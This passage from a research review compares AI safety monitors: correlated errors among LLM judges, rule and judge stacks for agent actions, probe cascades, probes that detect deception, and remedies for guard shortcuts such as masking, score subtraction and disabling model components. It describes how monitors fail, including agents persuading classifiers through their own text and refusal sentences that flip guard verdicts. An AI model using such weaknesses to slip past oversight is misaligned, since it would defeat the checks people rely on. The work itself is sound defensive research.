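On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/4.13). Five judges were already equivalent to 1.96, and at this correlation no number of judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The equivalent number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on the other datasets, including one where judges chose the better of two answers.

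The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. A simulation in which the judges kept their individual error rates but erred independently predicted about 94% for the panel. On the two other inference datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected from independent judges, even when it could use the correct answers. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

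Some of this is less discouraging for safety monitors than it looks. Kohli identified the best judge with the same labels that scored the panel, and the best judge differed between datasets, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might do worse. People also disagree on many of the items, so a judge can be marked "wrong" for good reasons. Most importantly, a majority vote discards a lone correct verdict, while a stack of monitors that acts on any flag uses it. All nine judges were wrong on only 5.1% of the items, so at least one was right on the other 94.9%. However, acting on every lone dissent would produce many false positives.

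### Adding rules to language models

If language models tend to make the same mistakes, adding a monitor that works differently might help more than adding another language model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this with 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, such as shell commands, 560 of which should have been blocked. The monitors were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language-model judges.

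The rules missed 13.4% of the 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, or 7 actions, which is about what we would expect if their errors were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% had 5.2%, or 29 actions, in common, an error correlation of 0.43. The misses of a judge from another company, DeepSeek, overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as theirs did with each other.

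Yang also measured what each monitor added to a panel of three judges. Summed over the four possible panels, the rules caught 86 actions that the panels had missed, and a fourth judge caught 22. These figures count a referral to a human reviewer as a miss. If referrals count as catches, the figures fall to 31 and 21, so the rules' advantage depends heavily on whether someone is there to review the case.

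A monitor can improve on its own without improving the combined system. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but they caught nothing that any of the three-judge panels had missed, because the new rules covered cases that were already easy for the judges.

The rules did well partly because their developers had tuned them on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after seeing failures on another. On the third, which the developers had not used, the rules missed 52.9%. At that rate, combining the rules with the judge doesn't help much even if their errors are independent, because the rules let through about half of what the judge misses. On a collection from another research team, every monitor missed most of the dangerous commands, and the overlap between rules and judges was about halfway between complete and none.

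Yang reports that the tests detected no correlation between rules and judges but did not establish independence. With so few joint misses, the data can't rule out a meaningful correlation. The comparison also doesn't hold the false positive rate fixed, so the two kinds of pair may block different numbers of harmless actions. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* points out that overlap measured on fixed inputs doesn't bound how often a stack fails against an adversary who adapts to it.

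### Why two studies of ensembles disagree

Koran, Yun and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Ensemble Monitoring for AI Control*. They built twelve monitors from one small model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying the prompt and fine-tuning, and used them to look for sabotage in code. Jha (2026) reports in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* that 94.6% of that study's diverse five-monitor ensembles beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at about the same cost. The study's best diverse ensemble of three gained 2.4 times as much as three copies of the same monitor.

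Jha used the same public data but a much more varied pool of 24 open models from nine families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The score was the AUROC restricted to false positive rates of at most 10%, scaled so that perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores 0.05. Single monitors scored from 0.03 to 0.803, and the best of the 276 pairs scored 0.808. That gain over the best single monitor is too small to mean anything when the pair was picked from so many.

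The studies conflict mostly because they compare ensembles with different things. Koran and colleagues used a single baseline monitor, while Jha used the ensemble's own best member. Jha shows the effect of this choice with six prompts for one model. The best panel of prompts scored 0.226, which is 52% higher than the baseline prompt's 0.149. By Jha's standard the panel gained nothing, because the best single prompt scored 0.228.

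The studies also address different practical questions. The 94.6% figure applies to an operator with a fixed budget choosing between five cheap calls and one expensive call. Jha addresses whether an operator who already has a good monitor would benefit from adding others, and finds that the answer is mostly no. The cheapest improvement may be to the prompt, since changing it alone raised one model's score from 0.07 to 0.23.

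Ensembles helped less as their members improved. Among pairs, the average result relative to the better member was −0.013 in the weakest quarter of the pool and −0.175 in the strongest. Jha acknowledges that part of this is mechanical, because a stronger pair has a stronger best member to beat. The pairs also averaged the two scores with equal weight, so a strong monitor lost a lot when its partner was poor, as with Llama Guard 3 in Karne's tests. Giving the better monitor more weight would avoid much of that loss. Still, the trend matches Koran and colleagues' own finding that their diverse five-monitor ensembles did not consistently beat GPT-5.1, a much stronger single model.

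Koran and colleagues chose diverse ensembles by looking for monitors whose scores had a low average correlation on attacks. In Jha's pool, this correlation barely predicted how much a pair would gain from being combined (a rank correlation of 0.05). Jha explains this by splitting the agreement between two monitors into two parts. Good monitors agree because some attacks are easier for any competent monitor to spot, but monitors can also share arbitrary errors. Pairs with more of the first kind of agreement tended to gain less (−0.25), pairs with more shared error tended to gain more (0.26), and the two associations cancelled out.

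The association with shared error has a surprising sign, and Jha declines to interpret either number because both depend on how good the monitors are. The split uses the other monitors' average score to estimate how easy each attack is to spot, which fails if those monitors are poor. It is easier to accept the practical lesson that choosing monitors that disagree tends to mean choosing bad ones, since better monitors agreed more with the rest of the pool (a rank correlation of 0.84). Agreement here means correlation between scores, which differs from r in the joint-miss formula because r compares only misses. Two excellent monitors may rank attacks in nearly the same order and have almost no misses to share.

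Jha then chose ensembles using attacks by one model and tested them on attacks by six others. An ensemble of three monitors chosen for skill alone scored 0.723. Giving moderate weight to low correlation left the score unchanged, and choosing for low correlation alone lowered it to 0.068, close to guessing. The best single monitor, which Jha had picked using separate data, scored 0.733.

Mixing model families brought no measurable benefit here either. In an earlier pool of 22 monitors, models from the same family agreed significantly more than models from different families, but the difference was no longer significant after Jha added two more monitors. Such results, including Jha's own, depend on which monitors are in the pool. Jha's pool had few strong monitors, all of them far smaller than today's leading models, and the task was a single kind of code review.

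### Cascades

In the cascade described earlier, a language model decides only the cases where a probe is uncertain. This can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms, because the probe may confidently flag an attack that the language model would have missed, or confidently pass a harmless input that the language model would have flagged. The cascade only helps in this way if the probe is right in the cases where it is confident and the language model would be wrong.

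Kramár and colleagues' results for Gemini suggest that one monitor can catch attacks that another misses. The probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreak techniques, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%, although Flash did better on attacks that developed over several turns. The weighted average of all the error rates was 2.04% for Flash alone and 2.64% for the probe alone. A cascade that used the probe first and sent some inputs on to Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error rose again when still more inputs went to Flash. The error bars overlap, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

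Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give a reason to doubt that cascades usually improve accuracy. They tested two fast classifiers, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, on grading essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Language-model judges cost 16 to 357 times as much but were significantly more accurate than either classifier in only a minority of comparisons.

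The classifiers and the judges mostly failed on the same cases. When the classifier Jev was confidently wrong, the judges gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. Cascades from a classifier to a judge beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even though Rao and Callison-Burch used the correct answers to set the thresholds. Replacing the judges with their makers' more expensive models didn't help.

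Some of the shared errors may come from the human labels. Most judges gave lower grades than the human raters, possibly because the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. The Decider is also a language model, fine-tuned from a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. A probe trained on labelled cyberattacks has less in common with a prompted language model, which may be why the Gemini cascade did better. Neither study tested whether a cascade helps when both monitors rely on the same cue.

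### Probes for different kinds of deception

An operator can give each monitor a narrower job instead of giving them all the same one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested this for deception. The team trained each probe on the difference between a model's activations under an honest instruction and a dishonest one. They wrote separate instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment and lying under pressure.

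On ten test datasets, a probe with a generic instruction to deceive had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe for all the datasets averaged 0.721, and picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest improvement was on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where the generic probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and a probe for pressured lying scored 0.697.

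The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the best probe for each dataset was chosen using that dataset's own results, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. To check how much luck was involved, they chose the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice, so the differences between probes are partly real.

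In another test, the team knew the kind of deception in advance and used the probe designed for it. They generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of these datasets but was among the three best probes on only 8. A probe designed for one kind of deception often detected another kind just as well.

An operator who doesn't know what kind of lie to expect would have to run all 16 probes together, which the study leaves to future work. If their combined false positive rate were limited to 1% and their false alarms never coincided, each probe could flag about 0.06% of honest answers. In the bell-curve model, a probe that catches 37% of its own kind of lie at a 1% false positive rate would catch 11% at 0.06%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because many of the probes give similar scores and would raise some of the same false alarms.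 Six of them had an average correlation of about 0.85, but probes that similar also add less to one another.

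## Does hiding or masking part of what a monitor uses help?

Adding more monitors leaves each one as dependent on its cue as before. A developer who knows the cue can instead try to stop it from affecting the verdict. They can withhold a whole channel, such as an agent's own explanations, or mask particular words during training or when the monitor is in use. They can also estimate the score that the cue would produce alone and subtract it, or disable the parts of the monitor's network that carry the cue to the verdict. Withholding and masking also remove any evidence of harm in the hidden text, while the other two methods keep the text but change how much it affects the verdict.

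### Withholding a channel

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own text or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, as justifications persuaded a small monitor in Howe and Carroll's experiments. It removes tool results because they may contain instructions an attacker has planted.

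Anthropic compared this design with others on real cases where the agent went further than its user wanted. The classifier did worse when it also received the agent's text and the tool results. When it received only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the agent less room to frame its actions. The comparison doesn't separate these two explanations.

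The full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users.

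The hidden channels sometimes contain evidence that the classifier needs. If an agent deletes a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. An agent's reasoning may also be the only place where harmful intent shows, so Anthropic treats monitors that read the reasoning as a complement to this classifier.

### Masking words

Developers of toxicity classifiers faced a similar problem before text guards existed. *SS-BERT* (2021) reports that identity terms, such as the names of religions and sexual orientations, appeared much more often in toxic training comments than in harmless ones, so classifiers learned to treat the terms as signs of toxicity.

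Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, compared two remedies. One replaced every identity term with the same placeholder. The other kept the text and added a penalty to the loss L:

L + λ × Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

Here aᵢ is the attribution of word i, an estimate of how much the word adds to the score, and tᵢ is the attribution the developer wants. Liu and Avci set tᵢ to 0 for identity terms. They calculated attributions by gradually changing a blank input into the real one and adding up each word's effect on the score along the way. The ordinary classifier assigned a 91.5% probability of being toxic to a sentence in which the speaker says they are gay, and 8.5% to the same sentence with "straight". With the penalty, both sentences got about 14%.

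The table covers real Wikipedia comments that contain identity terms, plus sentences made from templates. The two columns for real comments are calculated from the published error shares and F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall).

| Training | Toxic comments caught | Harmless comments flagged | AUROC on template sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57% | 1.3% | 0.885 |
| Placeholder for identity terms | 38% | 0.9% | 0.930 |
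| Penalty throughout training | 57% | 0.9% | 0.952 |
| Penalty added after training | 52% | 0.8% | 0.925 |

Replacing identity terms with a placeholder helped on the template sentences, where other words make a sentence toxic, but it reduced recall on real comments by a third. In some of those comments, the identity term is probably the insult itself, so masking it hides the evidence of toxicity.

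The penalty avoided this drawback when Liu and Avci applied it from the start. However, it requires a list of terms, and *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) notes that such annotations are hard to obtain at scale. A list of alarming words would also not directly help a monitor catch a mildly worded harmful request, which may contain none of them.

Masking a cue during training can help with such requests indirectly. In the earlier gradient starvation example, masking the cue only when the monitor is in use cuts the score from 4 to 0.24. If the developer masks it throughout training, the content is the only feature left to fit the labels, so its weight keeps growing.

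Recent work on language models mostly avoids simply deleting words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) argues that masking sensitive words in training breaks a request's grammar and meaning, so it instead trains reasoning models on harmless requests that contain the same words. *Models Know Their Shortcuts* (2026) uses gradients to find the words that a trained classifier relies on most, then trains a small add-on to keep the classifier's internal representation stable when those words are masked. This method improved toxicity detection under distribution shift without a word list or the original training data. But a word that strongly affects the score may be real evidence of harm, and gradients alone can't distinguish it from a shortcut.

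*Safety Reconstructed* masks words so that training covers the whole text and not just its most telling fragments. Its guard learns to fill in the hidden words given the label "safe" or "unsafe". The guard raised fewer false alarms on harmless prompts that look unsafe, and its confidence matched its accuracy better than Qwen3Guard's did (a calibration error of 0.09 against 0.14).

### Training a guard to mark the words behind its verdict

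A developer can also train a guard on which words should matter. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) trained small guards both to label a prompt and to mark the words that justify the label. GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels by answering two questions about each prompt, one presuming it was safe and the other presuming it was unsafe. Islam and Surdeanu used its word lists only if it gave the correct label both times, and kept only the words that appeared in both answers.

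They compared each guard with one built on the same language model but trained only on whole prompts. Marking words raised the larger version's F1 in all six tests on datasets it had not trained on, by 0.1 to 8.7 points. The largest gain, from 61.2 to 70.0, was on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that emphasises subtle, context-dependent toxicity. The smaller version improved in five of these tests but got worse on all three datasets it had trained on, by up to 7.9 points. This is moderate evidence that word labels help guards generalise, though several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

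Islam and Surdeanu also masked the words that the guard had marked with the most confidence. On the Aegis2 test set, F1 fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked and to 37.8 with three. On WildGuardMix, the F1 of a guard trained on that dataset fell only from 88.0 to 77.7 with three words masked. The researchers take these drops as evidence that the explanations are faithful, meaning that the marked words affect the verdict. The drops also mean that some verdicts depend on very few words. The guard was right to change its verdict if the masked words carried the harm, but the test doesn't show how often they did. It also has no comparison with masking random words.

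On XSTest, their larger guard scored 92.9 when trained on WildGuardMix, ahead of the other guards in the comparison. The word labels may not be responsible, because the comparison omitted the version trained without them. WildGuard, a much larger guard trained on the same dataset without word labels, scored 94.8 in Tasawong and colleagues' tests.

### Subtracting what the cue earns alone

Counterfactual inference estimates what a monitor would have scored if it had received only the cue. Tasawong and colleagues made this estimate for WildGuard by shuffling the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords. They then subtracted part of the shuffled prompt's score:

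adjusted score = f(X) − α × λ × f(shuffled X)

where f(X) is the guard's score before its conversion to a probability, α sets the strength of the correction, and λ depends on the share of the prompt's words that are on the harmful or safe keyword list. They corrected for one list at a time. The method needs no retraining, but the guard has to process every prompt twice.

The table shows WildGuard's average results on six test sets.

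| Strength α | Recall, harmful-list correction | Precision, harmful-list correction | Recall, safe-list correction | Precision, safe-list correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.6% | 69.2% | 93.6% | 69.2% |
| 0.6 | 90.9% | 72.7% | 94.6% | 67.0% |
| 1.0 | 86.3% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 65.1% |

At full strength, correcting for the harmful list raised the share of harmful prompts missed from 6.4% to 13.7%. Correcting for the safe list reduced it to 5.0% but lowered precision by about 4 points. The best F1 with a correction was 80.8, compared with 79.6 without one. Changing the threshold also trades recall against precision, and the published averages don't show that the correction does this any better.

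A small example shows why the gains are limited. Suppose the guard flags scores above 0, and a harmless command scores 1 while its shuffled version scores 3. If α × λ = 0.5, the correction subtracts 1.5 and the adjusted score is −0.5, which removes a false alarm. But a harmful request that scores 1.2, and 3 when shuffled, drops to −0.3 under the same correction. The guard then misses it because shuffling kept the words that described the harm, so the correction subtracted their contribution too. A mildly worded harmful request with no words on the harmful list would have a λ of 0, so a guard that missed it before would still miss it.

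Tasawong and colleagues similarly conclude that subtraction can reduce the effect of keywords but doesn't make the guard better at recognising intent. They therefore recommend dealing with shortcuts during training.

### Disabling the components that carry the cue

A language model's layers contain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which process each token separately. If a shortcut depends on only some of these components, a developer may be able to switch those off and keep the rest. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) found attention heads that responded to actors' names in film reviews and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. Switching off such heads reduced the shortcut's effect.

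Feng and colleagues applied this idea to guards that pass harmful answers containing a refusal sentence. Their method, sparse complementary masking, adapts a technique from *SafeSeek* (2026) for finding the components behind a model's safety behaviour. They first freeze all the guard's weights, then give every attention head and neuron a gate m, controlled by a learned number t:

m = 1 if σ(t) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

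A gate that jumps between 0 and 1 gives training no useful slope to follow, so the method uses the slope of σ(t) instead.

The gates divide the components between two branches. The retained branch uses those with m = 1, the complementary branch uses those with m = 0, and both share the rest of the network. Training adjusts only the gates, to minimise

10 × L_correct(m) + L_shortcut(1 − m) + 10 × L_sparse

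For most guards, L_correct is low when the retained branch reproduces the original guard's outputs on 75 refusals and 75 compliant answers. L_shortcut is low when the complementary branch reproduces the guard's wrong verdicts on up to 300 harmful answers whose verdicts a refusal sentence had flipped. L_sparse grows with the number of components in the complementary branch, so a component tends to land there only if it helps produce the mistake. Feng and colleagues then permanently set the complementary components to zero. Finding the gates takes a few hours on one processor, and the finished guard needs no extra computation.

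The table shows results on WildGuardTest before and after this treatment. The failure rate is, as before, how often refusal sentences flip correct verdicts, here with the sentences placed at the start of the answer. Recall and false alarms are for unaltered answers. The false alarms are calculated from the published recall and F1.

| Guard | Failure rate | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
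| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% → 2.9% | 67.4% → 72.0% | 2.1% → 3.3% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% → 11.7% | 74.1% → 76.6% | 3.0% → 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% → 8.5% | 75.5% → 78.0% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% → 0.4% | 64.2% → 77.3% | 5.6% → 11.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% → 0.4% | 62.4% → 77.3% | 2.6% → 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% → 0.4% | 76.6% → 73.4% | 4.8% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% → 0.0% | 81.2% → 82.3% | 4.9% → 5.1% |
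| Average | 16.4% → 3.4% | 71.6% → 76.7% | 3.7% → 5.8% |

Average F1 hardly changed on WildGuardTest (75.3 to 75.0) and rose from 76.7 to 79.2 on Aegis2, so Feng and colleagues conclude that the treatment broadly preserves ordinary performance. But every guard raised more false alarms on WildGuardTest, and the rate more than doubled for both Llama Guards. A guard that flags more of everything is harder to flip, so part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for flagging. This is unlikely to explain much of WildGuard's result, because its false alarms rose by only 1.2 percentage points, while its recall on answers carrying whichever refusal sentence worked rose from 29.7% to 69.1%.

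The gates were fitted only to refusal sentences at the start of an answer, but they also worked elsewhere. The average failure rate fell from 7.7% to 2.3% for sentences in the middle and from 12.2% to 2.8% for those at the end. On BeaverTails, a dataset not used to fit the gates, it fell from 17.0% to 4.0% at the start, with similar falls in the other positions. The same components therefore seem to account for much of the shortcut wherever the refusal appears. These tests used the same three sentences as the training, so they don't show whether the treatment works for refusals worded differently.

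Among the five guards that report refusals separately, the share of real refusals recognised fell only from 98.9% to 96.9%.

The treatment worked less well on the two GuardReasoner models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. These models also needed different training examples. Feng and colleagues paired a refusal sentence that had flipped the verdict with one that had not, and fitted the branches to the full reasoning as well as the verdict. Either the written reasoning or the different training could explain the weaker result. For instance, a model might repeat the refusal in its reasoning, and the repetition could also influence the verdict.

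The failure rate alone isn't enough to judge a remedy, because a guard that recognizes fewer harmful answers has fewer correct verdicts for a refusal sentence to flip. In a test on WildGuard, disabling only attention heads left a failure rate of 16.0%. Disabling only neurons reduced it to zero, but recall on unaltered answers fell from 67.4% to 30.1%.

### What the monitor relies on afterwards

Removing one cue can make a monitor miss harm that it used to catch. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains this with a simplified classifier that adds up evidence. Its margin on an input is

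margin = strength of the real property + cues that point the right way − cues that point the wrong way

and its verdict is correct if the margin is above 0. Suppose real harm has a strength of 2, blunt wording 1.5 and the command form 3. A blunt harmful request phrased as a question has a margin of 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, so the monitor catches it. If a developer removes the monitor's reliance on bluntness, the margin becomes −1 and the monitor misses the request. The remaining cue has gained no weight, but bluntness no longer offsets it. For a mildly worded question, the hardest case here, the margin improves from −2.5 to −1. It becomes positive only when the developer removes the command cue too.

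*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) acknowledges another risk, that a model may compensate by relying more heavily on the cues that remain.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, which he removed by editing the training pictures. Removing reliance on the background lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and removing reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the hardest group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background shortcut removed, 85.8% with the watermark shortcut removed, and 98.2% with both removed. In another test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Although these tests used image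 classifiers, the arithmetic applies to any monitor that adds up evidence from several cues.

How well a remedy applied after training works also depends on what the network has already learned. When Alavi retrained only the last layer of a network that had started from random weights, accuracy on the hardest group reached 19%, compared with 71% when he retrained the whole network. With a pretrained network and the bird photographs, retraining the last layer gave 95.7% and retraining the whole network gave 98.2%. Text guards start from pretrained language models, which may be why disabling components left most of their recall intact. But *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) cautions that training a language model to avoid a known bias doesn't ensure that it learns more robust features.

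None of the guard studies described here directly tested which cue the guard relied on next. Feng and colleagues could have done so by repeating a test they had run on the original guards, which measured responses to sentences without a refusal, but they report no such results for the treated guards. Anthropic's review of its classifier's mistakes comes closer. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had wrongly treated something in the session as the user's consent. Withholding the agent's text had not removed this reassuring cue, and withholding the user's messages as well would have made the classifier block actions that users wanted. Karne did find a replacement cue, but after retraining a guard, not after masking. That guard had seen indirect wording only in harmful requests and began to treat indirectness as a sign of harm.

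## Can training data teach a monitor to ignore a cue?

Karne's retrained guard and the refusal cue that Feng and colleagues studied both show that a style becomes a shortcut when it appears under only one label. The obvious remedy is to include examples of every style under both labels.

The evidence that a style provides in the training data is

evidence for harm = log( p(style | harmful) / p(style | harmless) )

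where the two probabilities are the shares of harmful and harmless examples written in that style. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of each, and a third of the harmful examples but only 2% of the harmless ones are indirect. The odds that an indirect example is harmful are then about 17 to 1. If a third of the harmless examples are indirect too, the odds are even, the logarithm is zero, and the style alone reveals nothing. A combination of styles can still give the label away, for example if indirect requests that contain harm words are always safe.

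The idea of using training data to teach a classifier to ignore a cue is older than text guards. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open text guard from the company Astroware AI, traces it to Kaushik and colleagues, who in 2020 revised documents just enough to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the revised ones, and classifiers trained on the revised documents failed on the originals. Training on both versions is called counterfactual data augmentation. A guard's developer can change whether a text is harmful and keep its style, following the 2020 approach, or change the style and keep the harm.

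Both kinds of edit can change more than intended. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which concerns models that score answers, warns that an edit meant to change one property can also change others that tend to go with it. It therefore adds pairs of equally good answers that differ only in irrelevant ways, and labels them as ties.

### Harmful and harmless requests at three levels of explicitness

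Karne used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and kept the other 197 for testing, so no version of a test request appeared in the training data. He fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on several datasets, each with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and averaged three runs per dataset. After each run, he reset the threshold to flag 1% of WildChat prompts.

In the table, "mild requests" are the 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. The false alarms are on 2,000 harmless prompts reworded to be indirect, and on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain harm words. The last two columns give the guard's average recall on 24 harmful test sets it had not trained on, and on those of the 24 that use persuasive framings.

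| Training data | Recall, mild requests | False alarms, indirect | False alarms, harm words | Recall, 24 unseen sets | Recall, persuasive framings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Original harmful requests | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% | 12% |
| Original requests, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Harmful requests at three levels | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% | 58% |
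| Harmful and harmless at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
| Both at three levels, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Both at three levels, plus matched harm words and distillation | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on the harmful requests in their original wording raised recall from 24% to 42%. Training on the same requests written at all three levels of explicitness raised it to 98%, so most of the gain came from the variety of wording rather than the extra examples of harm. But the guard trained on all three levels flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts when they were worded indirectly, compared with 0.7% when they were in their users' original wording.

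Karne then replaced the ordinary harmless training prompts with 450 WildChat prompts rewritten at the same three levels. False alarms on indirect wording fell to 1.1%, and recall was still 89% (95% interval 83% to 94%).

A language model wrote nearly all the indirect harmful requests, while the first harmless prompts came from real users. The guard with 98% recall could therefore have learned to recognise the model's style, which the test requests shared. Once the harmless prompts were rewrites too, that style appeared under both labels and could no longer separate them. The 89% recall after this change is much better evidence than the earlier 98% that the guard had learned to recognise harm in mild wording.

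Measurements inside the guard support the same conclusion. Before fine-tuning, indirect requests that Gemma refused lay 0.72 standard deviations further along the guard's harm direction than those it answered. Training on the original requests widened the gap to 1.20, and training on both sides at three levels narrowed it to 0.12. These figures include the 450 training requests, so the gap may be somewhat larger on new ones.

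The experiment gave a similar result with Llama Guard 3. Training on the harmful levels alone raised recall on mild requests from 5% to 99%, and training on both sides raised it to 91%. False alarms on indirect harmless prompts were 38% after training on the harmful levels alone and 1.3% after training on both sides. False alarms on harm words were much more common than with Qwen3Guard, at 30% even after training on both sides.

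### Why the usual remedy backfired

Developers often try to fix a guard that flags too much by adding hard negatives to its training data, which are harmless examples chosen because they resemble harmful ones. In the example at the start, adding 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench cut recall from 42% to 4%. The guard trained with them also caught nothing in the test sets with persuasive framings.

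The proportions in the training data explain much of this. Only 14 of the 647 requests, about 2%, were indirect as originally written. OR-Bench supplied half of the harmless examples, and if all of its prompts count as indirect, indirect requests were about 23 times as common among examples labeled "safe" as among those labeled "unsafe". A guard that passed every indirect request would have made few mistakes in training.

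When Karne added the same OR-Bench prompts to the data with safe and harmful examples at three levels, a third of the harmful examples were already indirect, so indirect wording was only about twice as common among the safe examples. Recall on mild requests stayed at 91%, but recall on persuasive framings fell from 36% to 4%, and average recall on the unseen test sets returned to 44%, the same as the original guard's. Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench prompts are indirect requests on sensitive subjects, much like the requests in those test sets. The harmful training requests covered one kind of indirect wording, but apparently not enough of the kind found in the OR-Bench prompts, which were labelled safe.

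The hard negatives also did little to reduce false alarms on harm words, which was their purpose. The rate fell from 13.7% to 9.6% with the original requests and from 9.4% to 8.3% with both sides at three levels, and the intervals overlap in both cases. The two kinds of harmless prompt may have too little in common, since OR-Bench prompts tend to be indirect, while XSTest prompts are plain questions that contain an alarming word.

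### Matching the harm words

For his last version, Karne took 450 safe requests that contain a harm word, had them written at all three levels, and added them to the harmless side. He also added a distillation term, which penalises the guard for changing its verdicts on harmless examples. The loss on a harmless example is

−log p(safe) + w × Σₖ sₖ log(sₖ / tₖ)

where sₖ is the probability that the fine-tuned guard gives to verdict k, tₖ is the probability that the untouched guard gave, and w sets the strength of the term. Suppose there are two verdicts and the untouched guard gave a harmless question a 2% probability of being unsafe. If fine-tuning raises that to 50%, the ordinary loss is 0.69 and the distillation term adds 1.27. If it rises only to 5%, the term adds less than 0.02.

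False alarms on XSTest fell from 9.4% to 4.8% (about 23 prompts to 12). With the extra requests but no distillation term, the rate was 6.8%, so both changes seem to help, though the intervals overlap. Using 1,500 harm-word requests instead of 450 made no further difference.

The improvement came with a drop in recall on persuasive framings, from 36% to 23%, although recall on a group of adversarial test sets rose from 69% to 74%. Some of the added requests combine indirect wording, harm words and the label "safe", so the monitor may have learned a weaker version of the OR-Bench shortcut from them. An operator has to decide whether false alarms or missed harm matters more. The trade-off was smaller on Llama Guard 3, where the same changes cut false alarms on harm words from 30% to 13% and raised average recall on the unseen sets from 44% to 48%.

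The training data also has to include ordinary harmless text. When Karne's only harmless examples were the harm-word requests, false alarms on XSTest fell to 0.3%, but the guard scored between 7% and 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts close to 1. Keeping false alarms at 1% required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall on mild requests fell to 40%. A similar problem arose when an earlier version took its harmless training prompts from OpenAssistant, another collection of conversations, but still set thresholds on WildChat. The thresholds rose above 0.99, and the guard trained on the original requests did worse than the untouched one. A text's source can also be a cue, and an operator whose traffic differs from WildChat might see smaller gains than Karne did.

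### Matched data for other monitors

The best independent test concerns activation probes that detect prompt injection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes on six open models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. In the usual training data, positive examples come from the moment after an agent reads injected text, and negative examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations. Position and length therefore predict the label, much as position did in the defences that Li and colleagues studied. A classifier using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98 on the standard test.

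Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of harmless example. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. A look-alike is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. The table shows median results over the six models. The first three columns give false alarms at the default threshold in applications the probe was trained on. The last column gives the share of successful attacks the probe caught in new applications, with the threshold set on normal traffic from the training applications.

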